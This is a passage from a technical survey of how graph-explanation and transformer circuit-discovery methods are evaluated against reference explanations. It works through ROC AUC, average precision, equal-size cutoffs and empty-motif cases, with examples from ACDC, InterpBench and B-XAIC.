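| A's top 20 edges | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.300 | 0.286 |

With a hard mask of six edges, A has found only one house edge. A ranked the other five between 8 and 20, but the mask places them all halfway down. With a mask of 20 edges, A has found the whole house, and discarding the order raises its score, because A ranked most of the wrong edges in the mask above the right ones. Forcing a curve through one point can therefore favour either kind of explainer, and the size of the effect depends on an order that the hard method doesn't provide.

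### Cutting the soft mask to the hard mask's size

A fairer test keeps the highest-scoring edges from the soft mask, as many as the hard method returned, and then compares precision and recall. Both subgraphs have the same number of edges, and the test doesn't require the size of the motif to be known.

The drawback is that the ranking can depend on how many edges the hard method returns. If it returns six edges, four of them from the house, it beats A, which has one house edge in its top six, and loses to B, which has five. If it returns 20 edges, five of them from the house, it loses to A and ties with B.

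Funke and colleagues used a different rule on BA-Community. They cut each soft mask to five nodes, the size of the house motif, and ran Zorro until it reached its target. They acknowledged that this favours the soft masks. In the table, "Gradient × input" scores a node by multiplying its features by the gradient of the prediction.

| Explainer | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro, 85% target | 0.95 | 0.90 |
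| Zorro, 98% target | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Empty explanation | 0.00 | 0.84 |

Zorro has the best precision and gradient × input has the best accuracy, which seems to be because Zorro's explanations were much smaller. An empty explanation gets only the five house nodes wrong and has an accuracy of 0.84, so a typical neighbourhood has about 31 nodes. At its 85% target, Zorro's accuracy of 0.90 therefore means about three errors, and its precision of 0.95 means that nearly all of them must be missed house nodes. Zorro would then have returned about two nodes and found about 40% of the house, compared with 89% for gradient × input. These are estimates from averages, but the sparsity that Funke and colleagues report for Zorro also corresponds to about two nodes.

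Zorro's precision is therefore higher partly because it stops early. The equal-size test would keep only the top two nodes of each soft mask, and the published figures don't show the precision for those two nodes.

Explanations of equal size are also difficult to obtain in practice. SubgraphX sets a maximum number of nodes, so the subgraph it returns may be smaller, and its number of edges can vary. When Bajaj and colleagues measured how much the prediction changed after removing an explanation, they could not fix the number of edges for SubgraphX or PGM-Explainer, so they compared samples of similar sparsity. Selecting samples this way risks testing the explainers on different graphs.

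Comparing node explanations with edge explanations also requires a conversion. Bajaj and colleagues convert a set of nodes to edges by taking every edge between two selected nodes. To convert edge scores to node scores, they give each node the highest score among its edges, and warn that this makes the comparison not completely fair to methods that score edges. Funke and colleagues instead split each edge's score equally between its two nodes and add up each node's shares. The two rules can rank nodes differently. A node with ten edges scored 0.1 gets 0.1 under the highest-score rule and 0.5 under the sharing rule. A node with one edge scored 0.6 gets 0.6 under the highest-score rule and 0.3 under the sharing rule. The sharing rule favours well-connected nodes, which Barabási–Albert graphs have by design.

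### Running the hard method at several settings

Researchers can get several points from a method that returns a subgraph by running it repeatedly, for example with different size limits in SubgraphX or different targets in Zorro, and then join the points into a curve.

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, compared SubgraphX with explainers that score edges. They retrained a GNN on the edges each explainer selected and plotted its accuracy against the share of edges kept, which they call sparsity. One run of an edge-scoring explainer was enough for every size, but for SubgraphX they ran a separate search at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

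The resulting subgraphs were not nested. Some of the nodes that SubgraphX selected at 30% were missing at 70%, and Rezaei and colleagues attribute large jumps in the curves to this. A ROC curve would have the same problem, because a larger subgraph from a new search may contain fewer motif edges than a smaller one, whereas a soft mask's recall cannot fall as the explanation grows.

Repeated searches are also slow. Funke and colleagues found that SubgraphX took an average of 4,895 seconds to explain one node of their artificial graph, while Zorro took 7 to 15 seconds. Five SubgraphX searches would therefore take almost seven hours per node. Yuan and colleagues report only 78 seconds for molecules with about 25 atoms.

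Zorro and SubgraphX can both supply explanations of several sizes from a single run. Zorro adds one item at a time, so recording the order gives a smaller explanation at each step. Yuan and colleagues note that users can take subgraphs of other sizes from the SubgraphX search tree. Along any path through the tree, each subgraph lies inside the one before it, so recall cannot rise as the subgraphs shrink. However, SubgraphX picks its answer by the score at the end of a path, and the larger subgraphs along that path may not be the best of their size.

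#### Steps or straight lines

The next decision is how to join the ROC points. Trapezoidal joining draws the usual straight line from each point to the next. Pessimistic joining uses steps, holding recall at the last value the method reached until the false positive rate of the next point, so it gives no credit for subgraphs between the two points.

The two areas are nearly equal when there are many points, but can differ a lot when there are few. The table gives the ROC AUC of hard methods that return the top edges of Explainers A and B as subgraphs of one size or of three sizes.

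| Sizes run | A, steps | A, straight lines | B, steps | B, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 edges | 0.158 | 0.557 | 0.824 | 0.911 |
| 6, 12 and 20 edges | 0.899 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.899 |
| Every size | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

A and B tie on their full rankings, but B is far ahead when the curve has one point, and A is ahead when it has three. In the first row, changing only the rule for joining points changes A's score by 0.40. In the second row, A's lead over B is 0.075 with steps and 0.023 with straight lines. A soft explainer whose curve uses every size gets a different kind of score from any of these. Evaluating the soft mask at the same sizes as the hard method, and joining both sets of points by the same rule, makes their scores comparable.

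Davis and Goadrich showed that joining points with straight lines is not valid in a precision-recall plot, so step-wise average precision is the safer choice there. It still depends on the subgraph sizes used. A's average precision is 0.078 with one size and 0.294 with three, while B's is 0.704 in both cases because B finds no more house edges between sizes six and 20. If recall falls from one setting to the next, the average precision formula subtracts area. Discarding the settings that perform badly would avoid this, but it would use the reference explanation to choose the settings.

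### Separate scores in ERASER

Researchers who work with text often report one score for rankings and another for finished selections. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. These passages, called rationales, serve as the reference explanations.

DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for explainers that give every word an importance score, and two F1 scores for methods that select words outright. Token F1 is computed over individual words, or tokens. Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 is computed over spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. A selected span counts as correct if the words it shares with a marked span make up more than half of all the words the two cover together.

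Suppose a person marks "the acting is superb" in the film review from the first example. A method that selects "acting is superb" shares three of four words with that span, so the match counts. A method that selects only "acting" and "superb" returns two spans, each sharing one word of four, so neither counts. Its IOU F1 is 0, although its token F1 is 0.67.

IOU F1 and token F1 can rank methods in opposite orders. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of a model that selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone. The version trained on human rationales has an IOU F1 of 0.124 and a token F1 of 0.285, while the version trained without them has 0.012 and 0.322. The second version matches people's word choices better but almost never recovers a whole phrase, which would happen if its selections were scattered.

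DeYoung and colleagues report results for selections and for importance scores in separate tables. Comparing the best result of each kind shows why the tables are separate.

| Dataset | Best token F1, selections | Best AUPRC, importance scores | AUPRC, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.417 | 0.259 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.812 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.519 | 0.606 | 0.594 |
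| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.701 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

On CoS-E, the importance scores reach 0.606, but random scores reach 0.594, so the importance scores' lead over the selections, which reach 0.519, may not mean they are better. Most of the selection models were also trained on human rationales, while the models that produced the importance scores were not. The large gap on FEVER may therefore have little to do with the form of the output.

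ERASER evaluates selection models and importance scores with separate measures, so readers can't tell which agrees better with people. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues describe cutting each ranking to the average length of the human rationales in its dataset. The same cut would have given the importance scores a token F1 to compare with that of the selection models.

### One ranking scored both ways

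Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, do make such a cut when they compare their text explainer, RTP, with 12 other methods. They use film reviews and INAS, a set of abstracts about invasive species in which experts marked the evidence for each hypothesis.

They score the full ranking by its precision-recall area, then keep as many words as the annotators marked in that text and calculate F1 for words and for spans. Using each text's own count reveals more about the annotations than using a dataset average would. Their span score is also more lenient than ERASER's, because it averages each span's best overlap instead of requiring an overlap of more than half. The scattered selection of "acting" and "superb" would get 0.25 instead of 0.

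They also average the word F1 over 19 cutoffs, from the top 5% of words to the top 95%. This avoids using the annotated length but lowers the highest possible score. If annotators marked 20% of a text, even a perfect ranking would average only 0.58.

On film reviews, the 13 methods finish in the same order on precision-recall area and on word F1 with the ranking cut at the annotated length, except that the last two swap places. On INAS, the same four methods lead on both scores, but the order below them changes more. CAR, which selects words separately for each class, falls from sixth to ninth, and Shapley value sampling rises from seventh to fifth.

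Scoring spans instead of words changes the results much more. Both F1 scores in the table use the annotated length. MaRC adjusts a mask for each text and favours long passages. L2E-MaRC is a network trained to predict MaRC's masks.

| Dataset | Method | PR AUC | Word F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INAS | CAR | 0.314 | 0.280 | 0.133 |
| INAS | Shapley value sampling | 0.309 | 0.320 | 0.009 |
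| Film reviews | MaRC | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.118 |
| Film reviews | L2E-MaRC | 0.565 | 0.534 | 0.104 |
| Film reviews | RTP | 0.567 | 0.544 | 0.195 |
| Film reviews | Trained on human annotations | 0.670 | 0.626 | 0.169 |

CAR leads Shapley value sampling by only 0.005 in precision-recall area, which is too small to mean much. The gap in span F1 is far larger, and Shapley value sampling scores barely above the 0.003 of random selection. Brinner and Zarrieß observe that Shapley value sampling gives high scores to a few informative words spread across the text. Those words can be correct without forming the passages an annotator would mark.

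On film reviews, MaRC is ninth on precision-recall area and third on span F1. The model trained on human annotations leads on both word-level scores, but RTP beats it on span F1. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to the training annotations, which covered shorter passages than those in the test set. RTP's design also helps, because it lets neighbouring words raise each other's scores, so RTP tends to select long passages.

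## Edge recovery in language-model circuits

Researchers can also use an explainer to look for the connections inside a model that produce a behaviour. This is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms that neural networks have learned. The connections form a graph and the explanation is a subgraph, so researchers can score it against a reference explanation, as they would for a house motif.

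Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. Every component reads from a running total and adds its output to it, so each component can use the output of any earlier one. Researchers draw an edge for each such pathway. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a small subgraph that is enough to produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

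A circuit explains how a model does a whole task, not how it made a single prediction, so each model-task pair provides only one reference explanation. The comparisons below use at most 17 reference explanations.

### ACDC and its ROC curves

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which automates a search that researchers used to do by hand. One of the paper's tasks gives GPT-2 Small the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt that gives no reason to prefer a later year. It then measures the KL divergence between the model's original output probabilities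 and the new ones, and permanently removes the edge if the divergence grows by less than a set threshold.

On this task ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Its precision was therefore 1, but precision doesn't measure how much of the manually identified circuit ACDC missed. Each run produces a hard mask, and testing a different threshold requires a new run.

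Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other methods on five tasks for which earlier work had described a circuit. They treated each edge as in the circuit or outside it. They wanted to know whether a method finds the subgraph that carries out the algorithm and whether it leaves out components that play no part. They used ROC curves because high recall corresponds to the first aim and a low false positive rate to the second.

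A low false positive rate is only weak evidence that a method leaves out irrelevant edges. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to work out who receives something. The reference circuit for this task has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph. A method that found all of them with a false positive rate of 3% would also return about 930 wrong edges, giving a precision of 0.53.

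To draw the curves, Conmy and colleagues ran each method at a range of settings, kept the settings on the Pareto frontier (those that no other setting beats on both rates), and joined the resulting points with steps. This selection uses the reference circuit to discard bad runs, which favours methods whose results vary erratically. Both ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, a rival that learns a mask by gradient descent, returned some subgraphs that fell short of the frontier.

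ACDC had the highest ROC AUC on three of the five tasks. On two tiny models compiled from computer programs, it did poorly when it replaced signals with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A circuit-finding method's ROC AUC depends partly on what it substitutes for a removed edge.

Conmy and colleagues also stated two limits. First, methods that optimise a single measure of performance tend to miss "negative" heads, which belong to the circuit but push the model away from the right answer. For IOI, ACDC found these heads only at very low thresholds, when it kept many more edges. Second, the reference circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. An explainer that corrects such a mistake gets a lower score.

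ROC curves have remained common despite these limits. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average ROC AUC of 97% on three tasks, and *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) draws stepped curves as Conmy and colleagues do. But both papers score attention heads instead of edges. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and about 32,000 edges, so an AUC over heads is not comparable with an AUC over edges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still uses ROC AUC over edges as its main measure.

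### InterpBench and circuits known by construction

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids hand-made references by choosing the circuit first and then training a model to use it. The method starts with a short program in RASP, a language whose operations a transformer can carry out. The Tracr compiler turns this program into a working transformer, so the program determines the circuit. Compiled models are poor test cases because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues train a second, more ordinary transformer to copy the compiled one component by component.

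The training method matches each attention head and MLP in the compiled model to a counterpart in the same layer of the new model. Both models are run on one input, but the activations of one matched pair are replaced with those from another input. The new model is penalized if its output then differs from the compiled model's.

This procedure, called interchange intervention training, never tests the components that have no counterpart, so they can perform part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues introduced a strict version that also swaps the activations of these components and penalises the new model if its output moves away from the correct answer. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the required output every time on validation data.

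Of InterpBench's 86 models, 85 come from programs and one performs a simplified version of IOI. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to test several circuit-finding methods. ACDC clearly beat a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole components, whereas the comparison between the two had been much less clear on the hand-made circuits. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge's signal, performed poorly. EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the original input, came close to ACDC.

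Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, and the training constrains them only on inputs from the task. The training also swaps whole components, so it tests the importance of components more directly than the importance of the edges between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, which mainly found that scores based on behaviour can rank the worse of two equally large circuits higher. When they converted InterpBench circuits to edges, copying only the listed edges could lose contributions that the full components make, so they kept every outgoing edge of each circuit component. The ten circuits they used then had between 72 and 587 edges. Other studies that use InterpBench count far fewer, so any result on it should be reported with the rule for counting edges.

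### A graph learner tested on 16 circuits

Most circuit-finding methods start from scratch for each model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* instead trains one graph neural network (GNN) on 25 model–task pairs with known circuits and applies it to 16 others. The GNN takes the transformer's graph and each edge's activations and gradients as input, and gives every edge an importance score.

The paper also adapts PGExplainer, which scores edges with a small neural network. The adapted version trains a new network for each transformer, aiming to preserve the transformer's output when corrupted signals replace those on low-scoring edges. This training needs no known circuits, but the paper used those of the 25 training pairs to guide its choice of settings.

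Many InterpBench models have the same circuit as another model. To keep test circuits out of the GNN's training data, the paper excludes 48 models that duplicate the circuits of eight others. The 16 test graphs have between 110 and 1,520 edges, with a median of 262. The median circuit contains 5.7% of its graph's edges.

The table compares ROC AUC with average precision and with the precision and recall of circuits limited to at most as many edges as the true circuit. The paper reports the mean over the 16 cases for average precision and the median for the other measures.

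| Method | ROC AUC | Average precision | Precision, true size | Recall, true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | highest | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| PGExplainer adaptation | 0.950 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Graph learning | 0.946 | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| ACDC | below 0.946 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | below 0.946 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |

Graph learning has a higher ROC AUC than ACDC and EAP, but ACDC and EAP have higher precision and recall at the true size. For a circuit of 15 edges, a precision of 0.534 and a recall of 0.462 correspond to about 13 proposed edges, of which about seven are correct, so more than half the circuit would be missing.

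Such a result is compatible with a ROC AUC of 0.946. Only 15 of the 262 edges belong to the circuit, so at that AUC an average of about 13 wrong edges rank above each circuit edge, almost as many as the circuit contains.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also tests a version of the GNN without message passing. Median ROC AUC falls from 0.946 to 0.926. At the true circuit size, precision falls from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300. Message passing therefore matters a good deal for recovering a circuit of about the right size, even though removing it lowers ROC AUC only slightly.

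ACDC leads in precision, but this may be partly because it stopped early. Its median precision is well above its median recall, which suggests that it often returned fewer edges than the limit allowed. Stopping early also helped Zorro's precision. ACDC's recall is slightly lower than that of EAP and EAP-IG.

By average precision, EAP-IG ranks first and ACDC second, and graph learning is almost level with EAP. Part of the change in order might come from comparing means with medians. But the PGExplainer adaptation also has a higher mean ROC AUC than graph learning (0.920 versus 0.903), so the choice of mean or median does not fully explain its better average precision. Their median ROC AUCs differ by 0.004, which is too little to rank them, because graph learning's median had a standard deviation of 0.014 over five training runs.

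The GNN had an advantage over the other methods because it learned from 25 circuits of the same artificial kind. Its results do not show how well it would do on an ordinary language model, for which no such training circuits exist.

### Ten sizes or every threshold

The ROC AUCs in the table come from curves with only ten circuit sizes, ranging from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The paper calls these "sparsity levels", but each is the share of edges kept. The next table converts these shares to edge counts for the median graph and gives the median recall of three methods.

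| Share kept | Edges allowed out of 262 | Recall, graph learning | Recall, ACDC | Recall, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2% | 5.2 | 0.390 | 0.096 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 13.1 | 0.688 | 0.762 | 0.929 |
| 10% | 26.2 | 0.892 | 0.978 | 1 |
| 20% | 52.4 | 0.975 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 131 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
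| 100% | 262 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three smallest sizes allow at most one edge in the median graph, so we can learn almost nothing from them about a 15-edge circuit. The sizes come from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and make more sense for larger models such as GPT-2 Small, where 0.1% of the edges is 32 edges. All three methods have found nearly the whole circuit by the time they keep 20% of the edges. Their ROC curves therefore look the same across most of the plot's width, and the differences come from two or three intermediate sizes.

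The paper joins the ten points with straight lines, so the area under its curve can fail to reflect where a missed edge ranks. Suppose a method ranks 14 of the 15 circuit edges first and puts the remaining one just below the middle of the list, at rank 132. Its exact ROC AUC is 0.968. If that edge is at rank 262 instead, the exact value falls to 0.933. The ten-point curve gives 0.949 in both cases because it has no point between 131 and 262 edges.

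*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also reports curves with a point at every distinct score, and the order changes:

| Method | Median ROC AUC, ten sizes | Median ROC AUC, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | below 0.946 | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | highest | 0.975 |
| EAP | below 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Graph learning | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| PGExplainer adaptation | 0.950 | 0.887 |

The PGExplainer adaptation drops from second place to last of these five, and ACDC moves to the top. Graph learning seems unaffected, but its two values belong to different GNNs, because cross-validation on the training pairs selected a different one of the 46 designs for each way of drawing the curve. For the GNN selected with all thresholds, removing message passing lowers the median from 0.945 to 0.858. The loss is much smaller for the GNN selected and scored with ten-size curves.

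The number of points may not fully explain PGExplainer's fall. In the ten-size evaluation, each method that scores edges could build its circuits either from the highest-scoring edges or by greedy search, whichever worked better on validation data. The other evaluation only cuts the scores at each threshold.

Using all thresholds also treats the methods unequally. ACDC has no importance scores to threshold, so its curve has at most 16 points from separate runs, plus the two ends, while the other four methods in the table have one point for every distinct score. The paper therefore treats the ten-size version as its main result, since it tests every method at the same sizes. A better compromise would keep the common sizes but choose them to suit the graphs, for example with several between half and twice the size of a typical circuit. EAP-IG is the safest choice on the present evidence, because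 it comes first or a close second on both versions of ROC AUC and first on average precision.

### Wrong edges and missing edges

ROC AUC combines false positives and false negatives into one score, and counting each separately can be more informative when circuits are small. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. A penalty pushes most of the regression weights to zero, and the nonzero weights become the circuit's edges. The method needs no gradients from the transformer and averaged 16 seconds per case, compared with 49 for EAP-IG.

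Yin and colleagues tested it on the 16 main InterpBench models and the IOI model, and scored it by structural Hamming distance, the total number of errors. They also list wrong and missing edges separately for the 16 main models:

| Method | Wrong edges per case | Missing edges per case | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.514 | 0.299 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 0.852 | 0.491 |
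| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 0.705 | 0.398 |

Yin and colleagues call 0.44 a false positive rate, but it is a count of edges, not a share of the edges outside the circuit. The counts look small because the circuits are small. The 16 circuits in their version of the benchmark have 53 edges in total, or 3.3 on average, so missing 1.90 edges per circuit means missing more than half.

CircuitLasso selects slightly fewer wrong edges than EAP-IG and misses slightly more true ones. Yin and colleagues consider wrong edges generally worse in practice than missed ones, which would favour CircuitLasso, but their results for individual models weaken that argument. All of CircuitLasso's wrong edges come from two models, on which EAP-IG selects exactly as many. EAP-IG's extra wrong edges come from two other models. On one of these, EAP-IG selects one wrong edge but also finds one of the three true edges,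 while CircuitLasso finds none of the three.

CircuitLasso also returned an empty circuit for two models whose true circuits have two edges each. An empty circuit contains no wrong edges, so these failures help keep CircuitLasso's count of wrong edges low. For both models, EAP-IG found one of the two edges and added no wrong ones. CircuitLasso's lower count on this benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that it is better at rejecting irrelevant edges.

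A single ROC AUC would have hidden most of this, because it weights the two kinds of error very differently when the circuit is tiny. The smallest test graphs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* have 110 edges. Suppose the true circuit in a graph of that size has three edges, and a hard mask marks each edge as in or out. If the ROC curve is drawn as straight lines through the mask's single point, missing an edge lowers the AUC by 0.167 and adding a wrong edge lowers it by 0.005, so one missing edge lowers it as much as about 36 wrong ones. Structural Hamming distance weights the two errors equally, but it doesn't distinguish a circuit with two wrong edges from one with two missing edges. A researcher needs separate counts of wrong and missing edges to decide whether to prune the proposed circuit or keep searching for the rest of it.

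## Empty explanations and averages over many graphs

CircuitLasso's empty circuit was wrong because each of those true circuits had two edges. But for some predictions, an empty explanation is correct. If a model labels a molecule harmless because it contains no nitro group, no bond in that molecule matters more than any other. The reference explanation then contains no edges, and most of the scores described so far can't be used.

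### Scoring an explanation when there is no motif

Suppose a harmless molecule has 30 bonds and an empty reference explanation. Recall is 0/0 because there are no motif edges to find. ROC AUC compares motif edges with other edges, so it has no pairs to compare. Average precision is computed from increases in recall, so it is undefined too.

When none of a molecule's 30 bonds belong to the ground-truth explanation, precision, F1 and the Jaccard index are 0 whether the explainer selects one bond or all 30. If it correctly selects nothing, all three are 0/0, and the evaluation code has to assign a value by convention. The false positive rate and structural Hamming distance are still defined, and both increase with the number of wrong bonds. One wrong bond gives a rate of 1/30 and a distance of 1, while ten give 10/30 and 10.

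To compute those two scores, we must first reduce each soft mask to a set of edges. The cut-off can't be a fixed number of edges, because keeping the top six would give every explainer six false positives on this molecule. An explainer can return an empty set only if the cut-off is based on the edge scores.

When Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on MUTAG, they avoided the problem by scoring only the mutagenic molecules, because the others have no explicit motif. Their results don't show what PGExplainer does with a harmless molecule. It might spread its scores evenly, or it might pick out a few bonds as if they were toxic. For their illustrations, Luo and colleagues highlighted the ten highest-scoring edges of a MUTAG molecule, and that rule would highlight ten bonds in a harmless one as well. Their other graph-classification dataset, BA-2motifs, doesn't test this case either, because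 each of its two classes has its own motif.

### B-XAIC and its outlier test

The B-XAIC benchmark tests both situations. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, labelled 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, using seven explicit rules. Each rule also determines which atoms and bonds belong to the reference explanation. In the table, an indole is a pair of fused rings common in nature, and PAINS are 480 patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening.

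| The molecule contains | Molecules with an empty reference | Average share of atoms in the reference, if not empty |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| Phosphorus | 86.8% | 4.3% |
| A halogen | 44.1% | 6.0% |
| An indole | 63.2% | 31.3% |
| A PAINS pattern | 67.1% | 34.1% |
| More than four rings | 1.3% | 64.0% |
| A ring of more than six atoms | 94.3% | 27.1% |

Ring counting has few empty references, presumably because a model has to use the rings even when a graph has only two or three.

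When a pattern is present, Proszewska and colleagues use ROC AUC to measure how well an explainer ranks the pattern's atoms or bonds. When it is absent, they use a standard rule to check for outliers among the scores. A score is an outlier if it lies below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. An explanation gets 1 if it has no outliers and 0 otherwise.

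Suppose nine atoms have scores of 0.40, 0.41 and so on up to 0.48. Q1 is 0.42 and Q3 is 0.46, so the limits are 0.36 and 0.52 and the explanation passes. If the top atom scored 0.60 instead, the limits would stay the same and the explanation would fail. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same number, never changes the result, which is useful because explainers use very different scales. On molecules without the pattern, Proszewska and colleagues found that scores were uniformly near zero for one explainer and around 4.5 for another.

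#### Explainers that pass one test and fail the other

The next table gives results for a GIN, a type of GNN that learned most of the tasks well. The values are averages over seven tasks for atoms and four for bonds. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are variants of gradient methods that change how the signal passes backwards through the network.

| Explainer | Parts scored | Share passing when the pattern is absent | ROC AUC when it is present |
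|---|---|---|---|
| PGMExplainer | Atoms | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX | Atoms | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Deconvolution | Atoms | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GNNExplainer | Atoms | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | Atoms | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | Atoms | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| GNNExplainer | Bonds | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| PGExplainer | Bonds | 0.02 | 0.72 |

PGExplainer ranks the pattern's bonds better than any other explainer tested on this model when a molecule contains the pattern, but it almost always makes some bond stand out even when the pattern is absent. A test restricted to molecules with a motif, like the one on MUTAG, would not reveal this failure. Similarly, guided backpropagation has the highest ROC AUC for atoms but fails on more than half of the molecules without the pattern.

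PGMExplainer has the opposite weakness on some tasks. For PAINS, 99% of its explanations pass when the pattern is absent, but its ROC AUC is only 0.62 when the pattern is present. The corresponding figures for guided backpropagation are 32% and 0.79.

#### What the outlier test can miss

The outlier test is less suited to hard masks. Suppose an explainer scores the selected atoms of a 34-atom molecule 1 and the rest 0. If it selects three atoms, Q1 and Q3 are both 0, so the three are outliers and the explanation fails. If it selects ten, Q3 rises to 1, the upper limit becomes 2.5 and the explanation passes, although it highlights more than three times as many irrelevant atoms. SubgraphX returns a subgraph, so its pass rate of 0.94 may partly reflect the size of its explanations.

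The pass rate also depends on the multiplier of 1.5. With multipliers of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, GNNExplainer's atom scores pass 36%, 68%, 87% and 98% of the time. The ranking of the explainers changes less, so it is more informative than the pass rate. For example, PGExplainer stays last for bonds at every multiplier and never passes more than 3% of the time.

As a second check, Proszewska and colleagues report the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally an explainer distributes importance. It is 0 when every bond has the same score and close to 1 when a single bond has nearly all the importance. The published values are hard to reconcile with the outlier test. GNNExplainer averages 1.000 for bonds, which would mean that one bond dominates in almost every molecule. Such a bond would always be an outlier, but GNNExplainer passes the outlier test 56% of the time.

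Proszewska and colleagues rank explainers by the plain average of the outlier test's pass rate and ROC AUC, which can favor an explainer that gives no information. A uniform explainer, which gives every atom the same score, would always pass the outlier test and have a ROC AUC of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. On the GIN, that would beat 11 of the 14 explainers tested on atoms. For bonds, it would beat every combination of model and explainer in the benchmark, the best of which averages 0.71. The two results therefore need separate columns, and a combined score needs the uniform explainer's score beside it for comparison.

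### Comparing tasks with different base rates

The first version of the B-XAIC paper also named average precision as a measure. The latest version explains that it uses ROC AUC because it is difficult to find a good threshold for each explainer. Average precision needs no threshold either, so this reason doesn't favour ROC AUC over it.

The benchmark's base rates are a better reason. Random scores have an expected ROC AUC of 0.5 on every task, but their expected average precision rises with the base rate. In a molecule of 25 atoms, it is 0.15 when the target is a single boron atom and 0.68 when the targets are 16 ring atoms.

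Ranking the boron atom second out of 25 is a small mistake, but it gives an average precision of 0.50, lower than random scores achieve on the ring atoms. The ROC AUC is still 0.96. A plain average of average precision over the seven tasks would therefore combine values on different scales.

The average over tasks also hides large differences in how many molecules each result covers. For atoms, the overall pass rate weights all seven tasks equally, although the boron result covers nearly 98% of the molecules and the ring-counting result only 1.3%.

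### One score per graph or one pool of edges

Even within a task, researchers have to combine results from many graphs. They can calculate a score for each graph and average the scores, or put the edges of all the graphs into one list and score that list once. The two methods can give very different results.

| | Six motif edges | 94 other edges | ROC AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
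| Graph 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Graph 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two graphs | | | 1 | 1 |
| All edges pooled | | | 0.75 | 0.557 |

Each graph's ranking is perfect, but in the pooled list the 94 non-motif edges of graph 1 rank above the six motif edges of graph 2. Of the 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs of a motif edge and a non-motif edge, 6 × 94 = 564 are in the wrong order, so the ROC AUC is 0.75. For average precision, the first six motif edges contribute 0.5 at a precision of 1. The other six enter only when the list reaches 106 edges, so they contribute 0.5 × 12/106, or 0.057.

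The right method depends on how people will use the scores. Someone who looks at the top six edges of each graph finds both houses, and the average of 1 reflects that. Someone who applies one cut-off to every graph can't get both right, and the pooled score reflects that. A cut-off of 0.7 finds the house in graph 1 and nothing in graph 2, while a cut-off of 0.3 finds the house in graph 2 but selects all 100 edges of graph 1.

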